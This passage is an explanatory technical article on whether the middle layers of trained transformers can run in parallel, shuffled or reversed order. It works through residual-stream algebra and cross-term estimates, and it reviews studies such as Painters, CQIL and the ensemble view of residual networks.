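# Executing the middle layers of a transformer in parallel or in shuffled order

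## Residual layers and the ways of rearranging them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Its layers share one design and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and runs them in a fixed order, each on the output of the one before. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have run the middle layers of trained transformers in random order, in reverse, or in parallel on the same input. The output often got worse only gradually, even though the models were not retrained. Engineers care about this because running layers in parallel can reduce the time it takes to generate each word. The experiments also help show how much each layer depends on the work of the one before it.

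### What a layer does

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model keeps one running vector at each token position, starting with the embedding. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream does no processing of its own, so whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

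A layer has two parts, or sublayers. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. In the standard design the two run in sequence:

x′ = x + Attn(LN(x))

y = x′ + MLP(LN(x′))

LN is layer normalization, which brings a vector to a standard mean and size before the sublayer uses it. Substituting the first line into the second gives y = x + f(x), where

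f(x) = Attn(LN(x)) + MLP(LN(x + Attn(LN(x)))).

This f(x) is the layer's update, and it covers both sublayers.

Normalization here applies only to the input of each sublayer, not to the stream itself, an arrangement called pre-norm. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm, meaning that it normalized the stream after each addition to give LN(x + f(x)). Pre-norm is now the standard, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), because exploding gradients make post-norm models unstable in training. With pre-norm, the vectors in the stream can grow exponentially from layer to layer, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes. But because each sublayer normalizes its own input, a layer that runs at the wrong depth still works on a vector of the usual size.

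### Why layers can run out of order at all

Applying y = x + f(x) again and again gives the output of a network with L layers as

x_L = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + f_L(x_{L−1}).

He, Zhang and colleagues derived this form for image networks in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016). Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues give the language-model version in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). In that version, a final normalization and one matrix turn the sum into scores for the next token.

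A network without residual connections computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), so its third layer receives only the output of its second. Nothing in training gives the 17th number in one layer's output the same meaning as the 17th number in the next layer's, since one could permute the numbers in any one layer's output, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and leave the function unchanged. In a residual network, the 17th number of every layer's update is added to the 17th number of the same stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can still rotate the whole stream without changing the model's behaviour, but only by rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it, in all layers at once. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) started from this contrast in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They suspected that residual connections lead the middle layers to use a common representation, and remarked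 that standard multilayer perceptrons have nothing to encourage one.

The contents of the residual stream can change from layer to layer even though the layers share the same coordinates. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, Belrose and colleagues found that the stream's statistics differ more between two points the more layers separate them.

Nor does the sum make the order irrelevant. Addition commutes, but each term depends on where the layer that produced it stood. With three layers the full expression is

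y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + f₃(x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))).

The second layer's update is the sum of f₂(x), which it would have added without the first layer, and a cross-term, f₂(x + f₁(x)) − f₂(x), which comes from the first layer's change to the stream. Rearranging the layers keeps every layer's contribution in the sum but changes the cross-terms, so the damage depends on how large the cross-terms are. They tend to be small when the updates are small.

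### The precedent in image networks

The later work on language models started from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). The paper compares a 110-layer residual image classifier, grouped into 54 modules, with a plain 15-layer network of the VGG type. Both were trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Deleting any one layer of the plain network reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting one module of the residual network made no noticeable difference, except for the few modules that shrink the image.

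Veit and colleagues explain this result by counting routes. An input can pass through each of n modules or bypass it, which makes 2ⁿ routes from input to output. Deleting a module removes half of them, whereas deleting a layer from a plain network cuts its only route. Most routes are short compared with the network. With 54 modules, more than 95% of routes pass through 19 to 35 modules. When Veit and colleagues removed several modules at once, the error rose smoothly, reaching about 20% with ten modules gone. That is far below the 90% of random guessing but well above the 6.4% that He and colleagues had measured for an intact 110-layer network of the same general type. In a last test, Veit and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of modules, and the error again grew smoothly with the amount of disorder.

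Veit and colleagues interpreted this as "ensemble-like behavior", meaning that the network resembles a collection of shallower networks that still works when some of them are removed. They did not claim that it is a strict ensemble, and the algebra would not support that claim. Because f₂ is nonlinear, f₂(x + f₁(x)) does not split into one term per route, so the 2ⁿ routes in the diagram do not correspond to 2ⁿ separate outputs that are added together. The smooth decline would also occur if each module changed its input very little.

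### The rearrangements

Let Lᵢ(x) = x + fᵢ(x) denote a whole layer, and let x be the stream as it enters a stretch of three layers. The experiments on transformers can then be written in the following forms.

| Rearrangement | Output of the three-layer stretch | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | L₃(L₂(L₁(x))) | 3 |
| Skipping | x | 0 |
| Shuffling (here 1, 3, 2) | L₂(L₃(L₁(x))) | 3 |
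| Reversing | L₁(L₂(L₃(x))) | 3 |
| Averaged parallel | x + ⅓[f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x)] | 1 |
| Summed parallel | x + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x) | 1 |
| Pairing | L₃(x + f₁(x) + f₂(x)) | 2 |
| Single-layer repetition | L₂(L₂(L₂(x))) | 3 |
| Weight merging | x + f(x; θ̄), with θ̄ = ⅓(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) | 1 |

Skipping a stretch of layers is the baseline for the other rearrangements. If the model performs better with the stretch shuffled than with it skipped, the layers still contribute something useful in their new positions, and if it performs worse, they are harmful there.

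Shuffling has to be tested with many permutations, since some may work better than others by chance. Sun and colleagues average over ten random seeds. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, draw a new permutation for every pass through the model. Reversing the layers is the most extreme permutation, because every pair of layers runs in the opposite of its original order.

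The two parallel forms are easy to confuse because both feed the same x to every layer. Sun and colleagues average the layers' outputs. Each output contains x, so averaging leaves x unchanged but shrinks every update to a third of its size in a stretch of three layers, or a twelfth in a stretch of twelve. Calvo González and colleagues add the updates at full size. Summed parallel therefore loses only the cross-terms, while averaged parallel also loses most of each update.

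Pairing cuts the dependence between two neighbours and keeps the order inside each of them. Calvo González and colleagues replace layers k and k+1 by

x + f_k(x) + f_{k+1}(x).

The update of layer k is f_k(x) = A_k(x) + F_k(x′), where A_k is attention, F_k is the MLP, and x′ = x + A_k(x). The notation omits normalization. The update of layer k+1 has the same form, with its own A and F.

Each MLP still uses the output of its own layer's attention, and each pair of layers starts only after the previous pair finishes. Pairing layers 4 to 29 of a 32-layer model reduces those 26 steps to 13. The model's effective depth, the total number of sequential steps, is then 19.

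In single-layer repetition, Sun and colleagues replace every middle layer with a copy of the centre layer, keeping the number of steps the same, to test whether the middle layers all do the same job. Weight merging instead builds one new layer from the parameters θ of several. Its output is not the average of the old layers' outputs, because f is nonlinear in its weights. Even if two layers computed the same function with their neurons in a different order, a layer with their averaged weights would not compute that function.

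*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes two operations, interchange and replacement, which are small-scale versions of shuffling and repeating layers. Interchange swaps two layers, as in L₃(L₁(L₂(x))), to test whether their order matters. Replacement overwrites one layer with a copy of another, as in L₃(L₁(L₁(x))), to test whether one can substitute for the other. Interchange still runs every layer once, but replacement omits the overwritten layer's computation.

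Rearrangements that only change the sequence of layers can be written compactly as a list of layer indices. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation, following earlier work by Li and colleagues. Shuffling permutes the list, skipping shortens it, and repetition fills it with one number. Parallel execution and weight merging cannot be written as such a list.

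### How to measure the damage

Most of the studies use perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. A perplexity of 6.2, which Calvo González and colleagues measured for the intact Llama 2 7B on a sample of the RedPajama text collection, means that the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 6.2 equally likely tokens. Ratios are more informative than differences here, since any doubling adds the same 0.69 to the loss, and figures from different texts do not compare.

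The second common yardstick is accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which means little without the chance level. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, guessing gives 25%. The intact Llama 2 7B gets 45.8%. On Winogrande, with two options, guessing gives 50% and the same model reaches 74.1%. Sun and colleagues therefore rescale each benchmark so that guessing scores 0 and the intact model scores 1:

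score = (accuracy − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance).

Correcting for chance can make a large difference. Calvo González and colleagues report that one paired version of Llama 3.2 3B kept 83.6% of its MMLU accuracy, which fell from 56.1% to 46.9%. Counting only accuracy above chance, it kept about 70%. Rescaling does not solve every problem, however. Sun and colleagues summarize Llama 2's results on five benchmarks by their median, which stays the same however far the two lowest results fall.

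The third measure, KL divergence, compares the altered model with the intact one directly, so it needs no answer key. It is Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the next-token distributions of the intact and altered models. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they diverge. Garcia uses it to define the replacement distance and the interchange distance between two layers. KL divergence also registers shifts in probability that leave the model's first choice unchanged, so it can be large even when accuracy has barely changed.

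These results are most informative when the model is frozen, meaning its weights stay as training left them. No layer can then adapt to its new place, so any quality that survives must come from what the layers learned in the normal order. Fine-tuning afterwards tests instead whether the rearranged network can learn. Sun and colleagues keep Llama 2 frozen in their main experiments and fine-tune it only in a side test of skipping. Their other main model, BERT-Large, gives weaker evidence because its standard evaluation includes a fine-tuning step in which the model can adapt. They also run a check with BERT's own weights frozen and only an output layer trained. BERT is also a post-norm model (*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, 2020), so its residual stream is not a plain sum of updates.

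### Why the studies act on the middle

Models perform poorly when these changes are applied to the first or last few layers. Calvo González and colleagues found that shuffling the early layers or the last two layers of Llama 2 7B sharply raises its perplexity. The studies therefore keep the first and last few layers in their normal order and rearrange only the layers between them.

The evidence that layers resist rearrangement is firmer for the beginning of the network than for the end. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbours in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and found that deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. They infer that it works more like an extension of the embedding than like an ordinary layer. Swapping the last two layers was just as destructive in Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions.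 Garcia's figures for GPT-2 Medium are consistent with the first-layer result, with a replacement distance of 2.60 between the first two layers against 0.036 for the most similar pair. Garcia's figures for the last layer contradict each other, since every pair that includes it is reported as above 2.0, but every neighbouring pair except the first is reported as below 0.10.

The layer where the middle begins varies by model. In Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from 2025, Westerhoff and colleagues skipped and repeated every contiguous block and found a sharp boundary at layer 6. Accuracy collapsed when they skipped or repeated a block that included layers from both sides of it. Skipping layers past layer 25 had little effect on accuracy. However, they tested only one model on part of one multiple-choice benchmark, and a model can still pick the right option after its probabilities have shifted, so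 the late layers may matter more for generating text than this result suggests.

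## Why small residual updates make layers nearly commute

The damage from rearranging layers depends on the size of their cross-terms, and a short calculation gives an estimate of that size.

### Two layers

Take two consecutive layers with updates A and B. In the normal order they produce

x + A(x) + B(x + A(x)).

If A(x) is small, a derivative approximates the last term well. The Jacobian of B's update, written J_B, is the matrix of all its rates of change at x. Its entry in row i and column j is how fast the i-th number of B's update changes as the j-th number of its input changes. Multiplying J_B by a small change in the input gives, approximately, the resulting change in the update, so

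x + A(x) + B(x + A(x)) ≈ x + A(x) + B(x) + J_B A(x).

Here x stands for the stream at all token positions, because attention in B can depend on what A wrote at an earlier position.

Summed parallel execution produces x + A(x) + B(x), so its error is about J_B A(x), the linear estimate of the cross-term. Running B first produces approximately x + A(x) + B(x) + J_A B(x), so the error from swapping the layers is about J_B A(x) − J_A B(x). This difference is called the Lie bracket of the two updates. When it is zero, the layers commute to this order of approximation.

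Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, prove both formulas for the attention and MLP sublayers of one layer, and the proof works for any two smooth updates. They multiply both updates by a factor τ and show that both errors are proportional to τ², apart from a remainder of order τ³. Halving the updates therefore cuts both errors to about a quarter.

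The errors from swapping two layers and from running them in parallel can differ greatly. Swapping two identical layers changes nothing, but running them in parallel loses J_A A(x). If B's update depends on A's output but A's update doesn't depend on B's, swapping causes about as much error as running them in parallel. Swapping can therefore have little effect even when the two layers depend strongly on each other, as long as the two cross-terms are nearly equal.

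### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the stream has only two coordinates and starts at (1, 1). Layer A adds e times coordinate 2 to coordinate 1, and layer B adds e times coordinate 1 to coordinate 2.

| Arrangement | e = 0.1 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | (1.1, 1.11) | (2, 3) |
| B then A | (1.11, 1.1) | (3, 2) |
| Summed parallel | (1.1, 1.1) | (2, 2) |
| Averaged parallel | (1.05, 1.05) | (1.5, 1.5) |
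| Both skipped | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

A's update at the start is (e, 0). J_B has a single nonzero entry, e, which turns a change in coordinate 1 into a change in coordinate 2. Multiplying J_B by A's update gives (0, e²), which is exactly the term missing from the parallel version. The estimate is exact here because both layers are linear.

With e = 0.1, the two layers in their normal order move the stream by (0.1, 0.11). Running them in parallel and summing their updates misses about 7% of that movement, compared with about 45% when e = 1. At e = 0.1, averaging the updates instead makes the error nearly eight times as large, because it halves both updates, which makes the error proportional to e rather than e². Small updates make the cross-terms negligible, but they don't correct the shrinking that averaging causes.

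### Counting cross-terms over a longer stretch

For a stretch of M layers with updates f₁ to f_M, the same expansion gives

x + Σ fᵢ(x) + Σ J_j fᵢ(x) + higher-order terms,

where the second sum runs over every pair in which layer i comes before layer j. There are M(M−1)/2 such pairs. Parallel execution drops some of these cross-terms. Reordering inverts them, replacing J_j fᵢ with J_i f_j.

| Rearrangement | Effect on the cross-terms | For M = 10 |
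|---|---|---|
| Summed parallel | drops M(M−1)/2 | 45 dropped |
| Pairing | drops M/2 | 5 dropped |
| Reversing | inverts M(M−1)/2 | 45 inverted |
| Random order | inverts M(M−1)/4 on average | 22.5 inverted |

How the error grows with the number of affected cross-terms depends on their directions. If they are equally long and all point the same way, summed parallel over ten layers has nine times the error of pairing. If their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel, so the error grows with the square root of the number of terms and the ratio is three. In both cases pairing should have by far the smallest error of the four. With unrelated directions, inverting a cross-term causes √2 times as much error as dropping it, because inverting removes one vector and adds another of the same length. Random order should then have about the same error as summed parallel, and reversing about 1.4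 times as much.

Cross-terms vary in size, although these predictions treat them all as equal. Mudarisov and colleagues measured a cross-term inside each layer of several models: the relative change in the MLP's output when it reads the residual stream from before attention instead of after. They then ran attention and MLP in parallel in selected layers. In GPT-2-large, doing this in the 18 layers with the smallest change raised the loss by only 0.02, while doing it in the four layers with the largest change raised it by 0.29. In Mistral-7B, doing it in eight layers chosen for small changes raised the loss by 0.009, while doing it in four chosen for large changes raised it by 0.71. A few large cross-terms can therefore matter far more than many small ones. These cross-terms are between sublayers, so the loss figures do not carry over to pairs of whole layers.

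The count also leaves out the higher-order terms, in which one layer changes a second, which changes a third, and so on. In a stretch of ten linear layers, the full expansion has 1,024 terms, one for each of the routes that Veit and colleagues counted. Besides x, the ten updates and the 45 cross-terms, it contains 120 chains of three layers and many longer ones. A one-dimensional example shows when these chains matter. If each of ten layers adds 10% of the current value, a starting value of 1 grows to 2.59. Adding only the updates gives 2, and including the cross-terms gives 2.45. If each layer adds 30%, the true result is 13.8, but the updates and cross-terms bring the total to only 8.05, so the approximation can fail over a long stretch even when each layer's update is modest.

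### Normalization and the growing stream

Real layers are far from this worst case because layer normalization discards growth of that kind. Each sublayer's update depends on the direction of the stream at each position, not on its length. Making the stream ten times longer therefore divides each sublayer's Jacobian by ten, so an earlier write of a given size disturbs the later update one-tenth as much. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a stream of length 10 by 5.7 degrees and a stream of length 100 by 0.6 degrees. An update that lengthens the stream without turning it produces no cross-term in the next sublayer.

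A substantial part of each update runs along the residual stream. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (He, Zhang and Yan, 2026) splits the updates of several recent models into parts parallel and perpendicular to the stream, and rescales each part in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B as it processes text. Even small changes to the perpendicular part raised perplexity steeply, while a fairly wide range of changes to the parallel part had little effect. Removing the parallel part from the attention updates still lowered benchmark scores, possibly because that part lengthens the stream and so weakens the turns that later layers make. For the commutation argument, the total size of an update overstates the portion that can disturb the next layer.

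The stream lengthens with depth even without such alignment. If layers add updates of equal length in unrelated directions, the stream after n layers is √n times as long as one update, so the latest update is 1/√n of the stream's length. Alignment makes the stream grow faster. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, a 2026 paper, points out that some alignment is natural, since each layer computes its update from the stream.

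Training could compensate for the growth of the residual stream by giving later layers larger weights. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) notes that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this. Some compensation still happens, since *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that the learned scaling weights of the normalization layers grow steadily with depth in 16 pre-trained language models. This complicates reordering, because if a late layer's update is sized for a long stream, moving the layer earlier makes it change the direction of a shorter stream more than it would at its own depth.

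Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured the length of updates relative to the stream, averaged over all layers of each model. Their "effective depth" describes how similar the stream stays from layer to layer, and is unrelated to the number of sequential steps. The last column below gives the average relative length if all updates were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions.

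| Model | Layers | Measured update / stream | Equal, unrelated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The two columns are close, so accumulation alone could produce relative updates of about this size. This doesn't prove the simple picture correct, because Gahtan and colleagues also found that the updates of neighbouring layers are strongly correlated. Either way, updates are relatively smaller in deeper models, so these models should tolerate rearrangement better per layer.

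Averages over a whole model hide how much update size varies with depth. Across Qwen, Phi, Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia models, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds that the first few layers and the final ones change the residual stream much more than the layers between them. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that layers' relative contribution was steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Rearrangement also does the most harm where the updates are large, and the drop near the middle suggests that the second half of the middle layers should be the easiest part to rearrange.

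### Testing the premise on LLaMA

In *CQIL*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether neighbouring layers can share an input, then built a method that speeds up models by running such layers at the same time. They used the original LLaMA models of 2023 and a smaller model pruned from Llama 2. They first compared the layers' inputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Adjacent layers had very similar inputs, and the similarity was higher in deeper layers and in larger models.

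Because the residual stream accumulates updates, successive layers should receive similar inputs. If an update is perpendicular to the stream and 0.3 times as long, the stream before and after the update has a cosine similarity of 0.96. In an idealized calculation by Gahtan and colleagues, even completely unrelated updates give a stream that passes through fewer than two effectively distinct states, however many layers the network has. High input similarity therefore confirms that each update is small relative to the running sum, but it is weak evidence that the layers do little or work independently of one another.

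In their other test, Zou and colleagues measured the response itself. They gave one layer of LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, the input to the layer k steps earlier and ran every other layer as usual. This removed the chosen layer's cross-terms with the k layers just before it. The table shows perplexity for selected layers, compared with about 6 for the intact model.

| Layer given an older input | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 7 |
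|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 868.2 | – | – |
| 3 | 6.4 | – | – |
| 4 | 14.1 | 16.3 | – |
| 5 | 6.1 | 13.7 | – |
| 6 | 6.0 | 11.2 | – |
| 7 | 6.0 | 6.2 | – |
| 8 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| 11 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 31 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| 32 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 10.6 |

Giving a middle layer an input that is seven layers out of date has little effect. Zou and colleagues say the early layers are sensitive because their inputs are less similar and their errors spread through all later layers. They say the last layers are sensitive because they directly influence the output.

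The early rows show a more specific pattern. Between layers 3 and 31, perplexity exceeds 8 whenever the substituted input lacks the update of layer 3, and only then. For example, perplexity is 8.3 when layer 10 gets its input from before layer 3, but 6.3 when layer 11 gets an input without the updates of layers 4 to 10. So layer 3 of this model seems to write something that many later layers depend on. One candidate is the unusually long vector that Llama-type models build at the first token position in their early layers. Gahtan and colleagues found such a spike in Llama-3.1-8B, peaking at layer 2, but nobody has tested whether it explains the results for LLaMA-7B.

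Two things limit what the mild results in the middle show. First, the experiment alters only one layer at a time. With k = 7 it removes seven cross-terms, whereas running eight consecutive layers in summed parallel removes 28 and lets the errors feed into one another. Second, Zou and colleagues did not compare the substitution with skipping the same layer. Gahtan and colleagues found that removing the most dispensable layer of Llama-3.1-8B raises perplexity by no more than 10%. A layer that matters little will look insensitive to its input whatever it computes, which may explain part of the tolerance in the table.

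The small size of the updates is also not enough to explain the tolerance. Seven unrelated updates, each a fifth as long as the stream, would together turn it by almost 30 degrees. The cross-term depends on whether the earlier layers write in directions the later layer responds to. A layer's Jacobian can be large in a few directions and nearly zero in thousands of others. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) found that the dominant directions of neighbouring layers' Jacobians overlap about as little as random ones, except in a group of layers midway through the trained OLMo model, where the overlap reached 3.8 times the random baseline. This suggests that cross-terms between most neighbouring layers are small, although the comparison covers only the strongest directions and adjacent layers.

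### Layers as steps of a differential equation

A differential equation dz/dt = F(z, t) specifies how fast a quantity z changes at each moment. The simplest way to solve one on a computer, the forward Euler method, moves in steps of length h:

z_{n+1} = z_n + h F(z_n, t_n).

With h = 1, this is the formula for a residual layer. The residual stream corresponds to z, depth corresponds to time, and each layer's weights determine F at one moment. According to *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (Jiang, Cyr and colleagues, 2026), researchers proposed this interpretation for image networks in 2017 and extended it to transformers in 2021.

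In this picture, pairing layers replaces two steps of length 1 with one step of length 2, using the average of the two layers' rates of change. Summing the updates of M layers in parallel takes a single step of length M. Both methods solve the same equation more coarsely, and Euler's method loses accuracy as its steps lengthen. *A Neural ODE Interpretation of Transformer Layers* (2022) used the analogy to justify a layer design that runs attention and the MLP in parallel.

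The analogy also provides a way to correct the errors of parallel execution. Jiang and colleagues divide the layers into blocks on different processors and run all the blocks at once from guessed inputs. Each block's output then differs from the next block's guessed input. A coarser version of the network, with perhaps half or a quarter as many steps, runs in sequence and carries a correction for these mismatches through the network. Repeating the cycle brings the result closer to that of the ordinary sequential pass. Jiang and colleagues use the method to train transformers. Stopping after a few cycles leaves a systematic error in the gradients, which slows progress late in training. Their algorithm therefore checks whether the cycles still help and, if not, adds more or returns to sequential training.

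The analogy with differential equations assumes more than the commutation argument needs. For a stack of layers to approximate one differential equation, neighbouring layers must compute similar functions, so that F changes smoothly with depth. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, 2022) shows that without this smoothness, the gap between the network and the equation may not vanish, however deep the network is. Training does not always produce smoothness. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) finds that whether the trained weights vary smoothly depends on the activation function and the initial weights, and that some networks without smooth weights are more accurate. Two layers can commute almost perfectly while computing entirely different functions, provided neither responds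 much to the other's output. Good results from shuffling or pairing layers therefore don't prove that neighbouring layers are similar, which repeating a single layer or merging weights would require.

### When the approximation fails

Large updates are the most obvious cause of failure, and they occur at both ends of the network. Giving layer 2 of LLaMA-7B the input of layer 1 was by far the most damaging substitution that Zou and colleagues tried. Many moderate updates over a long stretch of layers can together cause the same problem.

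Even a small update can substantially change a later layer's output if that layer's Jacobian is large. Attention is prone to this because of its softmax. When two tokens have nearly equal scores and the scores are on a large scale, a slight change in the residual stream can shift most of the attention from one token to the other. The layer then copies information from a different token, which a linear estimate at the original input predicts badly. Normalization makes the problem worse early in the network, where the stream's norm is still small and an update of a given size changes its direction more.

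The approximation is also poor when a layer depends on specific information that an earlier layer wrote. The standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. An attention head in one layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in a later layer uses those marks to find where the current token occurred earlier in the text, and helps the model predict the token that followed it there. The marks may be only a small part of the stream, but the later head is highly sensitive to them. If both layers run on the same input, the marks are missing from what the later head reads.

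Csordás and colleagues looked for such dependences in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school maths problems. For each pair of layers, they subtracted the earlier layer's update from the later layer's input and measured how much the later layer's own update changed. This measures the cross-term directly, without the linear estimate. When they considered only effects on later tokens, strong dependences were sparse and not always between nearby layers. When they skipped one layer at a time, they found that layers in the second half of the network have little influence on the computations of later layers. Because they recorded the largest effect over all tokens and problems, their measurements can catch occasional dependences that an average over ordinary text, such as perplexity, can miss.

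## Shuffling and reversing the middle layers

If the middle layers make small updates, and the cross-terms between them are smaller still, a trained model should perform better with those layers in the wrong order than without them. Sun and colleagues compared the two on long stretches of layers in 2024 and published the work at AAAI in 2025.

### The design of the Painters study

Sun and colleagues started with the practical question of whether several layers could be merged into one. They compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, who pass a canvas along and each either add a few strokes or leave it alone. Because the painters all understand pictures in the same way, they can change places without ruining the painting, though some of the background may end up on top of the foreground. Owen He, whom the paper thanks, came up with the analogy after seeing early results, so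 it was not a prediction. The analogy is inexact because a brush stroke covers earlier strokes, whereas a layer's update hides nothing. The order of layers therefore matters only through the cross-terms.

The main experiments use two models. Llama2-7B has 32 layers of 202 million parameters each and predicts the next token. BERT-Large, a model from 2018, has 24 layers and reads a whole text at once. In each model, Sun and colleagues chose a stretch of layers centred on the middle of the network, starting with a single layer and adding one on each side at a time until the stretch covered most of the network. They ran the layers inside the stretch in reverse order, in random order, or not at all, and ran the layers outside it as usual. Each random-order score is an average over ten different orders.

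Sun and colleagues tested Llama 2 on five benchmarks: ARC (science exam questions), HellaSwag (commonsense), GSM8K (maths word problems), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and LAMBADA (predicting a word). They took the median of the five scores, rescaled to correct for guessing. They tested BERT on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and averaged the scores without rescaling them. Most GLUE tasks have two possible answers, so a BERT model that had lost all its ability would still score well above zero.

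Because every stretch is centred on the same point, a wider stretch contains more layers and also reaches closer to the sensitive layers at both ends of the network. When a score drops at a large width, the design cannot separate these two causes.

### Random order, reversal and skipping

Llama 2 and BERT both got gradually worse as more of their middle layers were shuffled or reversed. Shuffling did less damage than reversing, and both did less damage than skipping the same layers. Shuffling was one of the two least damaging changes in the study. The median score understates the harm to benchmarks that need mathematical or abstract reasoning, which fell fastest under reversal.

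Reordering is expected to do better than skipping when the cross-terms are small, because it changes only those terms, while skipping discards whole updates. In the two-layer example with two coordinates, the error from swapping the layers is about a tenth of the error from skipping both at e = 0.1, and nearly two-thirds of it at e = 1. Reordering should therefore lose most of its advantage where updates are large, as they are near the ends of the network.

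Sun and colleagues conclude that layers can still contribute when they receive inputs from different layers than in training. The comparison with skipping supports this for the middle layers as a group, but not for each layer, because a few useful layers could outweigh several harmful ones. It also doesn't show how the layers contribute. Skipping half the network reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final layers change its direction more than they would in the intact model. Shuffled middle layers could help partly by keeping the norm larger. Skipping them and multiplying the residual stream by a constant to restore its usual norm would test this, but Sun and colleagues did not run that control.

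### Why reversal does more damage than random order

Sun and colleagues suggest that reversal is worse than random order because it is the exact opposite of the trained order. Any random order leaves at least as many pairs of layers in their original sequence. This is correct about pairs, and reversal also inverts more cross-terms than a typical random order. It should therefore cause between 1.4 times and twice as much error, depending on whether the cross-terms point in unrelated directions or all in the same direction.

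However, the number of inverted pairs does not guarantee that result. Errors from different pairs are vectors, so some may cancel, and inverting all the pairs could then do less damage than inverting half.

In a stretch of ten layers, reversal also moves each layer farther on average than a random order does, five places instead of 3.3. Distance may matter separately from the number of inverted pairs. A late layer's update is sized for a residual stream with a larger norm, so it changes the stream's direction too much when the layer runs early. A random order has fewer inverted pairs and moves layers less than reversal does, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of distance and inversion.

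Averaging over ten orders also affects the comparison. Suppose one layer depends strongly on information from one earlier layer, as an induction head does. A random order keeps that pair in the right sequence half the time, and reversal never does. A random order keeps a chain of three dependent layers in sequence one time in six. The random-order average can therefore mix runs in which an important mechanism still works with runs in which it fails, so a smooth average curve does not mean that each order fails smoothly. The effect is larger for short stretches. With only three layers, one random draw in six is the original order, which does no damage.

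### Mistral, Pythia and BERT

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiments on Mistral-7B (2023) and Pythia-6.9B. Mistral-7B followed nearly the same trend as Llama 2, which they did not find surprising because the two models have similar architectures. For the same reason, this adds little evidence that the result is general. Pythia-6.9B tolerated every kind of change less well than the other two models, especially changes to layer order.

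Sun and colleagues do not explain Pythia's result, but a difference in design may account for part of it. Lad and colleagues note that Pythia runs the attention and MLP of each layer at the same time, on the same input. In Llama 2 and Mistral, the MLP reads the stream after its own layer's attention has added to it, so the MLP can depend on attention within the same layer, and moving whole layers around leaves that dependence intact. In Pythia, an MLP can use attention output only from earlier layers, so the dependence runs between layers, where shuffling can break it. Mudarisov and colleagues found that a few such dependences inside the layers of Mistral-7B matter a great deal, which makes the explanation plausible, but Sun and colleagues did not test it.

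Pythia models also seem fragile to changes other than reordering. Garcia removed five layers from Pythia-1.4B, choosing layers that could be swapped with others with little effect, and perplexity rose by 378%. The same procedure raised it by 45% in Qwen3-8B. Five layers are a larger share of Pythia's 24 than of Qwen's 36, and Qwen3-8B is much bigger, so the gap is not purely a difference between model families.

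The BERT results are weaker evidence about the effect of layer order than the Llama 2 results, because GLUE's standard procedure includes fine-tuning, which lets the rearranged layers adjust to their new positions.

### Shuffling every stretch of Llama 2 7B

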